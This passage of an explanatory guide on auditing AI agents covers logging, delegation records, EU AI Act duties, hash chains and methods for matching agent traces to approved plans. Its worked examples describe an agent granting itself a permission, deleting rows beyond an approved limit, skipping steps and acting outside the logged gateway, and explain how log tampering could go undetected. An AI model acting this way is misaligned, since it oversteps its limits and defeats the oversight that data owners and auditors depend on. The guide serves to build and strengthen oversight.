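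A larger problem for audits is that the conventions serve developers looking for faults. TinyFish notes in a commentary on the conventions that the agent attributes identify which software ran, but not who authorised it or under what constraints. An audit log therefore needs extra attributes for the approval identifier, the plan version and the person on whose behalf the agent acted. These are easy to add, but only before the run.

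### Sub-agents

An agent may give part of its job to another agent, called a sub-agent, which may do the same. In the September draft's example, a user asks her agent for a cheap flight. Her agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and she ends up with a non-cancellable business-class ticket. Without linked records, she can't tell which of the three agents went wrong or whom to ask for a refund.

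The simplest remedy is to send a few identifiers along with the work. In the design by Kuehlewind and Birkholz, every record has a trace identifier shared by the whole job, the identifier of the event that led to it, and a list of everyone in the chain so far. Nobody may remove or reorder earlier names. When an agent hands over work, it also creates a delegation record listing the two parties, the scope of the permission and its expiry time.

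Suppose the customer-records agent asks a sub-agent to find the duplicates. The delegation record should limit the sub-agent to reading the customer table, and its queries should include approval 0412 like any others. If they don't, the auditor will find queries that no approval seems to cover. If the sub-agent's log is missing, the main agent's log will show that a list arrived but not how the sub-agent compiled it.

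### How long to keep the log, and what EU law requires

A company should keep its logs for at least as long as problems take to surface. If a customer discovers in the eighth month that her record is gone, and the company deleted the log after six months, it can't use the log to find out what happened. It should keep the approval record and the stored text of the plan for just as long, because a log entry that refers to "0412, version 1" is of little use if nobody can find version 1.

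The EU AI Act requires logs for systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including some in recruitment, and Annex I covers products already subject to EU safety law. An agent that ranks job applicants would probably be high-risk, but one that removes duplicate customer records would probably fall under neither annex.

The Act distinguishes providers, who develop a system or put it on the market under their own name, from deployers, who use a system under their own authority. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) contains both definitions. A company that buys an agent and runs it on job applications is a deployer.

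| Article | Who | Logging duty | Annex III systems | Annex I systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Providers, through the system's design | The system can record events automatically over its lifetime | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| 19 | Providers | Keep the logs they control for at least six months | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| 26 | Deployers | Keep the logs they control for at least six months | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

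The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and entered into force three days later. It moved the duties for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), so older guidance that gives the 2026 date is out of date. MCP Blog (2026) notes that the delay did not change the logging requirements, including the minimum of six months.

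The law is fairly loose about what the log must contain. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 12* requires events relevant to three purposes: identifying risks or substantial modifications, monitoring the system after it reaches the market, and monitoring its operation. It sets out specific fields only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. Article 12 doesn't mention approved plans or protection against tampering. A log could arguably comply with it and still not show whether the agent stayed within the 200-row limit.

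The delay also gives companies less extra time than it seems to. Ben, a blogger at the software vendor Grepture, points out that a company can write its paperwork shortly before the deadline but can't create logs afterwards for earlier runs.

Logs can expose private information, because tool arguments and results can contain much of the data that the agent handled. Kuehlewind and Birkholz suggest that a record should refer to a tool's output by its hash, with the content held elsewhere under tighter control. An auditor can use the hash to verify the content but not to recover it, so someone still has to keep a copy. Hashing doesn't always hide the data, because anyone who sees the hash of a date of birth can hash every possible date and find the match. This is one reason to restrict access to the log as well.

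### Linking an action to what it relied on

A chronological log shows that the agent wrote a file and then deleted some rows, but not whether the rows came from the file. A provenance record also shows what each action relied on and under whose authority the agent took it.

The usual starting point is PROV, a model published in 2013 by the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for the web. PROV describes events in terms of entities, activities and agents. An entity is a thing, such as a file or a version of a table. An activity, such as a deletion, happens over a period of time, uses entities and produces new ones. In PROV, an agent is a person, organisation or program that is responsible for an activity. In the customer run, the second deletion is an activity that used the list and the customer table and produced a new version of the table. The AI agent carried it out on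 behalf of the data manager, and both are agents in PROV.

PROV-AGENT (Souza and colleagues, 2025) extends the model to AI agents by recording prompts and model responses alongside the data. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys this work and distinguishes influencing an action from justifying it. A tool's output can influence an action without justifying it. Similarly, a false note in an agent's memory may cause a deletion but doesn't support it. An auditor who shows that the agent read something before acting has therefore shown, at most, that it influenced the action.

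It can be hard even to establish that one step influenced another. In *GRADE*, Zhao (2026) proposes that each link in a provenance record should state whether it was observed, declared or inferred. An observed link is visible in the trace, as when two steps touch the same named file. A declared link comes from extra logging added to record reads and writes. An inferred link rests on an assumption, the weakest being that every step used everything before it. An observed link shows only that two steps had access to the same thing, not that one relied on the other. In one set of traces, Zhao had to link every database change to all the earlier reads because nothing showed which of them the agent had used.

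Zhao also tested whether such links help predict which runs fail, using six collections of traces, all with observed links. Adding measures of the links to a simple model based on run size improved its predictions in three of the six. Zhao then built counterfeit records in which each step depended on the same number of earlier steps, but on different ones. After correction for multiple tests, the real links did not predict failure clearly better than the counterfeits in any collection.

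This result is limited because two of the four measures could not change under that rewiring, and because predicting failure is a different task from tracing an action to its approval. It still suggests that a record can have the right overall structure while individual links are wrong, so an auditor should read the log entries behind any link that matters.

### Tracing one deletion back to its approval

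Suppose a salesperson can't find customer record 48213. The auditor starts with the missing row and works backwards, marking each link with Zhao's labels and extending them slightly to cover approvals.

| Step back | Evidence | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Row 48213 to database request 99310 | The database's log shows this request deleting the row | Observed |
| Request 99310 to gateway entry 5 | Both logs contain the request number | Observed |
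| Entry 5 to the list written in entry 3 | The agent's software logged that it read the file | Declared |
| The list to the query in entry 2 | The query came first, but nothing shows that the agent used its result | Inferred |
| Entry 5 to approval 0412, version 1 | The software that started the run added the identifier | Declared |

The inferred link can be checked against the query's result, which the gateway stored. The result shows that records 48213 and 31002 shared an email address and a date of birth, and that 31002 was older. If all 180 numbers in the list match the result, the list almost certainly came from it. Any row with a number that doesn't match needs another explanation.

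The approval record then shows that the data manager accepted version 1 at 10:14, 22 minutes before the deletion. Version 1 defines a duplicate in this way and requires the agent to keep the oldest record. The deletion was therefore within the plan, and the salesperson should look for the customer under 31002.

The Internet-Draft by Kuehlewind and Birkholz would standardise much of this. It proposes four types of record, covering conversations with users, actions, delegations and changes in permission. Each permission-change record stores the permission before and after the change and what triggered it, so an auditor can reconstruct what the agent was allowed to do at any moment. If the manager had raised the limit during the run, that approval would appear in one of these records.

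Companies can borrow the idea in *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (2026) but shouldn't treat it as a standard. Its field names are placeholders, and it is an Internet-Draft, which anyone can submit. The draft's history shows that on 6 July 2026 the IETF declined a request for a session on the subject, although the authors published a revised draft two months later.

### A hash chain

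All of this assumes that nobody has changed the log. Nian and colleagues rank log protection in four levels. At the lowest level, anyone with access can edit an entry unnoticed. The second level is an append-only log, in which nobody can delete or reorder entries. The third is a hash-chained log, in which each entry also contains a hash that depends on the previous entry. At the top level, the recording software adds a digital signature, so outsiders can verify the log without trusting the system that produced it.

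For a hash chain, let *eᵢ* be the text of entry *i*, *hᵢ* its stored hash and *H* the hash function. Then:

*hᵢ* = *H*(*hᵢ₋₁*, *eᵢ*)

A real system would use a function such as SHA-256, which is impractical to work out by hand. A toy version multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the number of rows deleted and keeps the last three digits. For the first entry, the previous hash is zero. Suppose that in another run the agent deleted 60, 100 and 80 rows, a total of 240, which breaks the limit of 200. Someone later changes the second entry from 100 to 40, so the total appears to be 180.

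| Entry | Rows deleted | Hash stored at the time | Hash recomputed after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 2 | 100, changed to 40 | 7 × 60 + 100 = 520 | 7 × 60 + 40 = 460 |
| 3 | 80 | 7 × 520 + 80 = 3,720, so 720 | 7 × 460 + 80 = 3,300, so 300 |

The auditor recomputes the hashes from the entries and finds 460 where the log has 520. The culprit could replace 520 with 460, but then the third hash should be 300 and the log still has 720. If the culprit changes 720 to 300 as well, the whole chain is consistent again. The auditor can then detect the alteration only if someone has kept the original final hash, 720, where the culprit can't reach it.

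That outside copy is essential, and it also guards against simple deletion. Without it, the culprit could delete the third entry unnoticed, because the first two still form a valid chain with a total of 160 rows. A company can send the latest hash to its auditor every few minutes, or register it with an outside service that issues receipts, as Kuehlewind and Birkholz propose. Entries made since the last copy can still be changed or deleted without detection. Signatures also help, as long as neither the agent nor the suspected culprit can use the signing key.

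None of this has to slow the agent down much. Aegis produces signed, hash-chained records as it checks each call, and Nian and colleagues report that the total delay was at most 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of calls. However, few systems seem to keep such records. Wang and colleagues surveyed 71 works and found little reporting of tamper-evident traces. They chose those works by following citations from 15 starting points, so they may have missed some.

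A valid chain doesn't prove that the log contains every action, or that each entry was true when the software wrote it. If the agent's script deleted rows without going through the gateway, the log will have no entry for the deletion, and the chain will still be valid. If a faulty tool reported "80 rows deleted" after deleting 800, the chain will preserve the wrong number. Only a second record, such as the database's log, can reveal either problem. Kuehlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that their design fails if a service refuses to record what happened, or if the operators of all the parts collude.

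### Accountability, auditability and auditing

*Auditable Agents*, by Nian and colleagues, mainly argues that developers should build agents with later audits in mind. It distinguishes three terms that people often use interchangeably. Accountability, the goal, means that an auditor can determine whether the system complied with a policy and who was responsible if it didn't. Auditability, a property of the system, means that it produces and preserves enough trustworthy evidence for the auditor to do so. Auditing is the work of reconstructing what happened and reaching a verdict. A company can run an auditable system for years without auditing it. If it hires auditors for a system that isn't auditable, they won't be able to determine much.

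The paper's central claim is that no agent system can be accountable without auditability. It breaks auditability down into five questions:

- What did the agent do?
- In what context did it act, including retries and approvals?
- Can the auditor decide from the record whether the action complied?
- Who was responsible, along the whole chain from user to tool?
- Can the auditor trust the record?

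These definitions make the central claim nearly true automatically, since an auditor who must reach a verdict from evidence needs the evidence. In a broader sense, a company can be accountable without any log, for example if it compensates every customer whose record disappears. The useful part of the argument is that a system can fail on any one of the five questions while doing well on the others, so a long and detailed log is not enough to show that an audit is possible.

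The evidence that current systems fall short is indirect. Nian and colleagues cite a scan of six open-source agent projects that produced 617 security findings, 269 of them critical. Most involved tools that accept unchecked input from the model. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that the scan didn't measure logging, but they argue that projects that lack basic security are unlikely to meet the harder demands of an audit. This is plausible but untested.

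If the logs are missing, an auditor may still be able to work out which agent wrote which part of the text. One method plants faint statistical signals in each agent's text that someone with the key can detect later. In tests with four to six agents, it attributed 82% to 87% of tokens correctly, but only 22% to 24% after the researchers removed all the agents' identifiers. The method must be set up before the run, and it can't show whether an action complied with a plan.

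### Signs of a bad log

Before relying on a log, an auditor should compare it with itself and with the records of the systems that the agent could reach.

| Sign | Possible innocent cause | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Numbering jumps from 3 to 5 | The logging software crashed, or numbers a call before it fails | Its error log, and the target systems for that period |
| The log has a call, but the target system has no counterpart | The call failed, or the database undid the change after an error | The reply stored in the entry, and the two systems' clocks |
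| The target system shows an effect, but the log has no call | A colleague or a scheduled job made the change | The account behind the change, then the operating system's log |

A gap in the numbering is the easiest of these signs to find, but an unbroken sequence is weak reassurance, because the software doesn't number calls it never records. It also helps if the log marks the start and end of each stage. Nian and colleagues point out that without these marks, an auditor may be unable to tell whether a stage didn't happen or wasn't recorded.

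Changes with no matching call in the log are the most serious sign, and auditors who start from the agent's log will never find them. They have to start from the system that was changed. In the customer run, the auditor would query the database for every change made under the agent's account between 10:14 and the end of the run, then look for each one in the gateway's log. If the database shows 181 deletions and the gateway's log shows 180, one row was deleted by a route the gateway doesn't cover. This works only if the agent has its own account. If it shares one with the night-time maintenance job, either could have made the extra deletion.

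If an auditor can't explain such a mismatch, they should mark the affected step "undecidable". Reporting it as compliant because the surviving entries look fine would reward poor logging.

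## Matching executed actions to approved steps

Once an auditor has a structured plan and a log worth trusting, comparing them takes five stages:

1. Clean the trace.
2. Map each tool call to a step in the plan.
3. Match the sequence of steps in the trace with the sequence in the plan.
4. Compare the arguments with the plan's limits.
5. Compare the actual effects with the expected ones.

Step matching (stages 2 and 3) pairs executed actions with approved steps to find steps that were skipped, added, reordered or altered. Two hypothetical runs of the customer-records plan illustrate why the other stages are also needed.

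- **Run 1: A, B, X, D, E.** The agent backed up the customer table, found the duplicates, granted its own account a new permission (X), deleted 340 rows and checked the count. It never wrote the list of duplicates to a file (C), and the plan allowed only 200 deletions.
- **Run 2: B, A, C, D, E.** The agent looked for duplicates before it made the backup. It did everything else in order and kept to every limit.

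The data manager would want to hear about Run 1 immediately and probably wouldn't care about Run 2, but a simple count of differences can't distinguish the two runs.

### Cleaning the trace

A raw trace can contain several entries for the same action. The gateway and the database may both have recorded the same deletion, and some software logs the start and end of a call as two events. The auditor joins these entries, for example by request number, puts everything in order by a single clock, and sets aside entries from other runs. If the manager approved an amended plan during the run, the auditor also splits the trace at the time of that approval.

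Cleaning the trace can destroy evidence, so failed and blocked calls should stay in it, marked as such. An attempt to delete 1,000 rows matters even if the database rejected it. The auditor should keep the raw trace and list every entry they merged or removed, with the reason.

### Mapping tool calls to steps

Next, each call gets the label of a plan step, or X if it belongs to none. Some calls are easy to label. For example, copying the customer table into the backup table can only be step A. But this stage is the most error-prone of the five, because tool calls and plan steps often don't match one to one. A single step may take several calls, and a single call may carry out several steps.

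One call can do several things. A shell command is a line of text that tells the operating system to run programs, and it can chain several of them together:

`copy_table customers backup && python dedupe.py && drop_table backup`

This imaginary command makes the backup, runs a script and then deletes the backup, but the log may show it as a single call. If the auditor labels the whole call as step A because it starts with a backup, the audit will miss the deletion, which the plan forbids. The auditor has to split the command into three actions, and somebody still has to read the script or the database's own log to find out what the second action did.

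One step can also take many calls. An agent searching a large table for duplicates might run forty queries, one per postcode area, all belonging to step B. If the auditor counted them separately, 39 would look like additions to the plan. Grouping the calls by step solves this but can hide overlaps between steps. If the agent copied the table in ten parts but started deleting rows after the sixth, the grouped trace would still list A before D, as if the backup had finished first. The auditor should therefore record the first and last call in each group and check that the last call of A came before the first call of D.

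Some tools serve more than one step. In the customer plan, B and E are both read-only queries on the customer table. If the agent follows the plan exactly but the auditor mistakes the final count for another search for duplicates, the labels become A, B, C, D, B. E is missing and there is an extra B, which makes two differences, as many as in Run 1. Labeling errors that hide a real deviation are more dangerous. If the auditor decides that the new permission in Run 1 was preparation for deleting rows and labels it D, the labels no longer show the most worrying action in the run.

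The original papers on comparing logs with process models offer limited help with matching actions to steps. Van der Aalst, Adriansyah and van Dongen (2012), in *Replaying History on Process Models for Conformance Checking and Performance Analysis*, assume that the analyst already knows which event belongs to which activity. Rozinat and van der Aalst (2008), in *Conformance Checking of Processes Based on Monitoring Real Behavior*, discuss the mapping in more detail, noting that several tasks may produce the same type of event and that some tasks, such as a telephone call, may leave no event. They also assume that the analyst removes every event that matches no task before the analysis.

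They consider this reasonable because such events are often low-level status messages, but concede that it may cause problems where people can insert extra activities into a running process. Agents often insert extra activities, and this convention would remove X from Run 1 before the comparison began.

Their measure of log coverage, the share of log entries that match some task in the model, is a partial safeguard. It is four out of five for Run 1 and five out of five for Run 2. Whenever it is below 1, the auditor should read each unmatched call.

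A simple program can label a call when the plan's fields determine the label. A person or a language model has to label the rest, and "unclear" should be one of the options. It also helps to have a second person label a sample of calls without seeing the first labels. If the two sets of labels often differ, they are too unreliable for the later stages to depend on.

### Token replay

Conformance checking compares an event log with a process model. It comes from process mining, the study of business processes through the records they leave, and companies were using it long before language-model agents existed. In an agent audit, the labelled trace serves as the event log and the approved plan as the process model.

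Token replay, the method Rozinat and van der Aalst use, works a little like a board game. The model is a Petri net, a diagram in which tasks are linked by places that can hold tokens. A task may happen only if every place leading into it holds a token. It consumes those tokens and produces one in each place that follows. The software plays through the log in this way and keeps four counters:

- Produced: tokens that tasks put down, plus one at the start.
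- Consumed: tokens that tasks picked up, plus one at the end.
- Missing: tokens the software had to create because the log contained a task that the model did not yet allow.
- Remaining: tokens left over when the log ends.

Suppose the auditor draws the customer plan as a straight line from A to E. In Run 1, B leaves a token in front of C. The next task in the log is D, but the place in front of D is empty, so the software creates a missing token. At the end, the token in front of C is still there. In Run 2, B comes first, so the software has to create a missing token for it. A then puts a token in front of B, where it remains.

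| | Produced | Consumed | Missing | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1, after removing X | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Run 2 | 6 | 6 | 1 | 1 |

The paper's formula turns these counters into scores of 0.80 and 0.83, but the positions of the leftover and missing tokens are more informative. In the paper's example, an insurer must consult an expert on every high-value claim. When one log was replayed, 51 tokens were left over before the consultation and 51 were missing after it, so 51 claims had skipped it. They made up a fifth of the high-value claims, but the whole log still scored about 0.995.

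Token replay is easy to follow, but it penalizes consecutive skips too lightly, as Rozinat and van der Aalst themselves point out. An agent that skipped both B and C would leave one missing and one remaining token, the same as an agent that skipped only C.

### Optimal alignment

An alignment pairs the trace with a path that the plan allows, one move at a time. A move that appears in both is a match. A move only in the trace is a step the agent added, and a move only in the plan is a step the agent skipped. The standard version described by van der Aalst and colleagues assigns a penalty of 0 to each match and 1 to each added or skipped step. The optimal alignment has the lowest total penalty.

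For Run 1, it looks like this:

| Trace | A | B | X | – | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | A | B | – | C | D | E |

The agent added X and skipped C, so the cost is 2. For Run 2, with the plan still drawn as a straight line, it looks like this:

| Trace | B | A | – | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | – | A | B | C | D | E |

The method again counts two deviations. It has no move for "same step, different position", so it treats a step out of order as one addition and one omission.

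The software finds the alignment with the lowest total penalty the way a navigation program finds the shortest route. Each point on the map combines a position in the trace with a position in the plan, each move leads to another point, and the software searches for the path from start to end whose moves add up to the smallest penalty. Van der Aalst and colleagues mention A\*, a well-known shortest-path algorithm. Van Zelst writes in *Repairing Alignments of Process Models* that computing alignments takes an extremely large amount of computation because of the number of combinations. This shouldn't matter for one run of a five-step plan, but it may for thousands of long runs under a plan with many parallel steps.

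A trace can have several optimal alignments. Run 2 also has one in which the agent skipped A at the beginning and added a backup after B. The manager would be far more alarmed to read "the agent skipped the backup" than "the agent searched early". If the software reports a missing step, the auditor should check whether the same step appears elsewhere in the trace as an addition.

Run 2 has a deviation score of 2 only because the auditor modeled the plan as a fixed sequence. The approved plan's order terms allow A and B in either order. If the model includes both orders, Run 2 scores 0 and Run 1 still scores 2. Auditors should therefore build the model from the plan's order terms, not from the alphabetical order of the step labels.

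Van der Aalst and colleagues give a larger example of the same mistake, with 1,391 reimbursement requests. One of their models contains only the most common path, which 455 requests followed exactly, and its total alignment cost is 2,884. Another model allows for choices and parallel work, and its total alignment cost is 0. But a model that allows too much has the same effect as approving a vague plan. Rozinat and van der Aalst show one that allows every task at any time and therefore fits every log perfectly.

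Unit costs also treat every added step alike, so granting a permission costs the same 1 as looking up a postcode. Van der Aalst and colleagues allow different weights, so that skipping a payment can cost more than skipping a minor check, and replacing a thorough examination with a casual one can cost 0.8. But somebody has to choose these weights, and *History-based construction of log-process alignments for conformance checking* describes costs set by human judgement as error-prone. It proposes deriving them from past executions instead.

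Giving common deviations lower weights may help to find the most probable explanation of a mismatch, but it seems risky as a measure of seriousness. If agents regularly skip the backup, skipping it would presumably get a low weight. The list of added and skipped steps is a more useful finding than their total weight, whichever weights the auditor uses.

### Comparing arguments and effects

So far the comparison has used only the names of the steps. D matches D in both runs, although one deletion kept to the limit and the other broke it. The last two stages show this difference.

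| Comparison | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence, plan drawn as a straight line | Added X, skipped C: cost 2 | A and B swapped: cost 2 |
| Sequence, using the plan's order terms | Added X, skipped C: cost 2 | Cost 0 |
| Arguments | 340 rows against a limit of 200, and no approved list | Nothing |
| Effects | 340 records gone, and the agent's account has a new permission | Only the listed records gone |

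The auditor compares the arguments of each call labelled D with the limits for step D, adding up the rows across calls because the limit of 200 applies to the whole run. The plan also allows the agent to delete only numbers in the file from step C. Run 1 has no such file, so none of its deletions was on an approved list. Because the agent skipped C, it also missed the point where it should have noticed that the list was too long and stopped to ask.

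To compare the effects, the auditor needs the state of the affected systems before and after the run. For the customer table, the backup supplies the earlier state, if somebody confirms it is complete. The auditor can then check whether only the listed records are gone, as the plan expected. For permissions, the auditor needs a separate record of what the agent's account could do before the run. The trace shows that the agent granted itself a permission, but only the account's current settings show whether the account still has that permission.

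Some drift appears only at this stage. Many databases can be set up to delete a customer's orders automatically along with the customer. In such a database, the agent could follow A to E in order and delete 180 listed customers, and the orders table would still lose rows. That would violate the plan's ban on changes to any other table, even though the sequence and the arguments would both match the plan.

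Checking only the effects isn't enough either. *MANTRA* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent may skip a required safety check and still reach the correct final state. If the agent had deleted the right 180 rows without first making a backup, the customer table would still look correct.

### Rules over traces

An auditor can also write down rules that every acceptable run must obey, without describing a complete path. "No deletion before a backup" is one such rule. Temporal logic, a branch of logic that deals with order in time, gives rules like this an exact form that a program can check. It has a small set of operators, which include:

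- G *p*: *p* is always true.
- F *p*: *p* is true now or at some later point.
- *p* W *q*: *p* stays true until *q* happens, and if *q* never happens, *p* stays true to the end.

The symbol ¬ means "not" and → means "if … then". Four rules for the customer plan could look like this:

| Rule | In temporal logic | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deletion before a backup | (¬*delete*) W *backup* | Passes | Passes |
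| No deletion before the list exists | (¬*delete*) W *write list* | Fails | Passes |
| No changes to permissions | G ¬*grant* | Fails | Passes |
| A count after every deletion | G (*delete* → F *count*) | Passes | Passes |

Run 2 passes every rule because none mentions the order of A and B. The main attraction of rules is that they allow whatever they don't forbid, but this is also their main weakness. If nobody had thought of the rule about permissions, Run 1 would have failed only for the missing list. None of these rules covers the number of rows, so the auditor still has to compare the arguments separately or add a rule that counts the rows.

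Small differences in a rule's wording can change the result. Suppose the agent makes the backup, finds 350 duplicates, writes the list and stops to ask, as the plan requires, without deleting anything. This run passes the rule "no deletion before a backup", as it should, but it may fail the rule "the backup comes before the deletion", because no deletion occurred. Anand and colleagues use different operators for these two meanings. With `after`, if a call occurs, it must come after another one, whereas `precedes` also requires both calls to occur. An auditor who uses `precedes` here will penalise the agent for stopping correctly.

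A rule about calls also doesn't check whether they succeeded. If the backup failed and the agent deleted the rows anyway, the trace still contains a backup call before the deletion. The rule needs to refer to the reply, as in "no deletion before a backup that returned success".

### AgentLTL

In *AgentLTL*, Elkoussy and Perez (2026) present a language for such rules and test how well agents obey them. The language builds on DECLARE, an earlier process-mining system that describes a process by its constraints. Rules can refer to a tool's name, arguments, results and number of calls, and users can add their own functions, for example to total the rows deleted. A program checks the rules without a judge model (a language model that assesses traces), so the same trace always gets the same result.

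Each rule has a weight, and the compliance score is:

score = 1 − (weight of the broken rules) / (weight of all the rules)

For the tests, Elkoussy and Perez wrote 12 kinds of procedure with loops, branches and lists to process. The tools had names like "tool_a" and performed simple arithmetic, so an agent couldn't rely on general knowledge. A program executed each procedure correctly and derived the rules from that reference run, which had between 2 and 50 calls. The rules fell into six layers. Seven models then attempted the tasks, with 360 runs per model in each setting.

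| What the rules check | Weight of each rule | Share passed, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of branch | 2.0 | 65.2% to 100% |
| Arguments given in the task | 1.5 | 74.1% to 100% |
| Order of the whole sequence | 4.0 | 11.1% to 68.6% |
| Order within pairs of calls | 3.0 | 14.4% to 80.5% |
| Number of calls | 3.0 | 86.4% to 98.3% |
| Exact arguments, including computed values | 1.0 | 68.1% to 99.6% |

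Every model scored lowest on the layer that checks the order of the whole sequence, partly because the rule is so strict. Every call in the reference run has to appear in the reference order, so one misplaced call is enough to fail. DeepSeek-V4-Pro passed this layer only 15.3% of the time but gave the right answer in 94.4% of its runs. Qwen3-Next-80B had a higher compliance score than DeepSeek-V4-Pro (0.874 against 0.735) but gave the right answer in only 43.3% of its runs.

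Elkoussy and Perez attribute many of the order failures to shortcuts, such as sending several calls at once when the procedure required one after another. Such a shortcut is usually harmless when the calls are forty look-ups, but not when they are a backup and a deletion.

They also used the rules to block calls during the run. When the software blocked a call with a warning but allowed it if the agent repeated it, compliance rose for five of the seven models and fell slightly for the other two. In a stricter setting, the software ended the run after repeated violations. Compliance was lowest in this setting, of the three tested, for three models according to the paper's results table, or four according to its text.

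Some rules can only be checked after a run ends, so they can't be enforced by blocking actions. For example, if a rule requires a count after every deletion, nobody can tell during the run that the agent has broken it, because the agent may still do the count.

A further experiment tested whether agents' answers came from what they had looked up. The researchers asked three models where to find particular functions in 16 public software projects, and required every file name, identifier and number in the answer to appear in a tool's output. With an ordinary prompt, the largest model answered correctly about half the time, but none of those correct answers met the requirement, presumably because the model was relying on memory.

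A similar rule would suit the customer plan, requiring that every record number the agent deletes appear in the result of step B. The experiment also revealed that an agent can pass by refusing to answer, because it then names nothing. Likewise, a run with no deletions would pass the record-number rule, so the auditor has to check separately that the agent did the work.

These results come from artificial tools that each do one thing, which makes the mapping trivial. They don't show how well the rules would work on an agent that writes shell commands. Elkoussy and Perez acknowledge that somebody has to write the rules in advance, that they did not study what happens when the rules are wrong, and that the rules can't change during a run. If a manager approves a change to the plan halfway through, the auditor needs a second set of rules for the rest of the trace.

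They also used the compliance score as a training reward for a small model, and both its compliance and its accuracy rose. This is a good result for the developer, but an auditor should be wary of scoring an agent with the same rules its developer used to train it. By Goodhart's law, the score may then be a less reliable measure of conduct that the rules don't cover.

### MANTRA

People who write the rules by hand may leave one out or make one too strict. MANTRA is a method for finding such errors before anyone uses the rules. Anand and colleagues start from a written manual and a list of tools. A language model generates a task covered by part of the manual and writes checks for it, such as "the agent must check the inventory" or "the agent must not create a purchase order". Separately, the model describes the same part of the manual as a set of states and lists what each tool requires and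 changes.

A solver called Z3 then compares the two versions. A solver is a program that searches for values satisfying a set of logical conditions or proves that none exist. Here it looks for two kinds of imaginary run:

- One that passes all the checks but breaks the description of the manual. The checks may be too weak, or the description too strict.
- One that fits the description but fails exactly one check. That check may be too strict, or the description too permissive.

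In one task, an agent had to supply an employee with a monitor. The first set of checks required the agent to check the inventory and assign someone in the warehouse to fetch the monitor, but allowed these steps in either order. Z3 produced a run in which the agent assigned the person before checking the inventory. That run passed the checks, so the software added a rule that the inventory check must come first.

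The process repeats for up to five rounds, and any remaining disagreement goes to a person. For the published set, the researchers discarded those cases instead. They generated 703 test cases in six areas, including airline cabin safety and customer service, and kept 285. The longest manual had 16,644 words.

The two versions could agree and both be wrong, because the same language model wrote both and could have misread the manual the same way twice. Anand and colleagues inspected the validated cases and found no example of this. Z3 checked only runs of up to 16 calls, so it could have missed conflicts that need longer runs.

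Their inspection did find other problems, which anyone writing checks for an approved plan is likely to meet. One check would have failed a delivery to "London, United Kingdom" because it expected "London, UK". Another required the agent to give a diabetic patient cookies, although a different part of the manual listed several other suitable foods. Some rules wouldn't fit the format at all, such as the cabin-safety manual's rule that the crew shouldn't tell passengers about a bomb threat. Banning all announcements would be far too broad and banning one exact sentence would be useless, so a person or a judge model has to check limits on what a message means.

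Anand and colleagues then ran six models on the tasks, five times each, and sorted the 10,895 failed checks by cause. In 76% of them, a required call was missing. In another 20%, the agent made a forbidden call, and in 2% it made the right calls in the wrong order. Most of the missing calls were look-ups. In one task, a customer wanted to exchange an item in an order that could no longer be changed. One model looked everything up and correctly changed nothing. Two others looked at the order and went straight to changing it in all five attempts. Most of the six models were small or cheap, so the strongest current agents may skip fewer look-ups.

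The 2% seems to contradict AgentLTL's results, where order was the weakest point. Much of the difference probably comes from how the researchers wrote their rules. Elkoussy and Perez checked the order of the complete sequence. Anand and colleagues used about three to six checks per task on average, and they counted a failed order check as a missing call if one of its calls was absent. An auditor who reports that "most departures concern order" should therefore say which rules produced that result. The number of failed checks can also overstate the number of mistakes, since one mistake can fail several checks, as a hasty change did in the exchange task.

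Running all of MANTRA would usually be excessive for a single approved plan, but its search for a run that passes every check yet breaks the plan is still worth doing, even by hand. It would expose, for example, a 200-row limit that someone had mistakenly recorded as applying to each delete command instead of to the whole run.

### Choosing a method

The choice depends mainly on how much the plan fixes in advance.

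| Type of plan | Suitable method | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed procedure | Alignment, with token replay as a quick first look | Penalises a valid path that the plan did not foresee |
| Branching plan | Alignment with all the branches, plus a check of each branch's condition | Accepts a branch that the agent had no reason to take |
| Open-ended work | Rules over the trace, plus a comparison of effects | Passes anything that nobody wrote a rule about |

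Branching plans need the extra check because a basic alignment compares only step names. The customer plan has a branch after step C. If the list has more than 200 entries, the agent must stop and ask; otherwise it carries on. An agent that found 230 duplicates and carried on without asking would produce the trace A, B, C, D, E, and the alignment would show no deviations. To catch this, the auditor has to check the length of the list and work out which branch applied.

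An open-ended task, such as "find out why sales fell in March", may have no approved sequence of steps to compare with the trace. The auditor can still check that the agent read only the permitted tables, sent nothing outside the company and changed no data. These checks can show that the agent stayed within its limits, but not that it carried out the investigation the manager had in mind.

A fixed procedure can also go wrong unexpectedly. Suppose the tool for copying tables is down, so the agent exports the customer table to a secure file and uses that as the backup. The alignment shows that the agent skipped A and added X, at a cost of 2, the same as Run 1. Like the invoice agent's switch to the ledger, this departs from the plan but may well be harmless.

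If the same workaround keeps appearing, the plan probably needs changing. In *Repairing Process Models to Reflect Reality*, Fahland and van der Aalst study how to repair a process model so that it can replay the log. Such a repair to an approved plan can only be a proposal for the next version, which the manager has to approve. An auditor who changed the plan before matching the old run against it could make any run fit.

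## Scoring plan fidelity, and how often agents depart from their plans

Step matching gives an auditor a list of departures for each run. Someone comparing hundreds of runs, or two versions of an agent, usually wants a plan fidelity score as well. The score normally ranges from 0 to 1, where 1 means the trace matches the plan completely.

### Phases, order and extra actions

Liu and colleagues calculate three fractions for each run and combine them. They call the parts of a plan "phases"; in the customer-records plan, these are steps A to E.

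- **Plan phase compliance (PPC)** is the share of planned phases that occur at least once in the trace.
- **Plan order compliance (POC)** uses the point at which each planned phase first occurs. It is the size of the largest group of phases whose first occurrences are in the planned order, divided by the number of planned phases.
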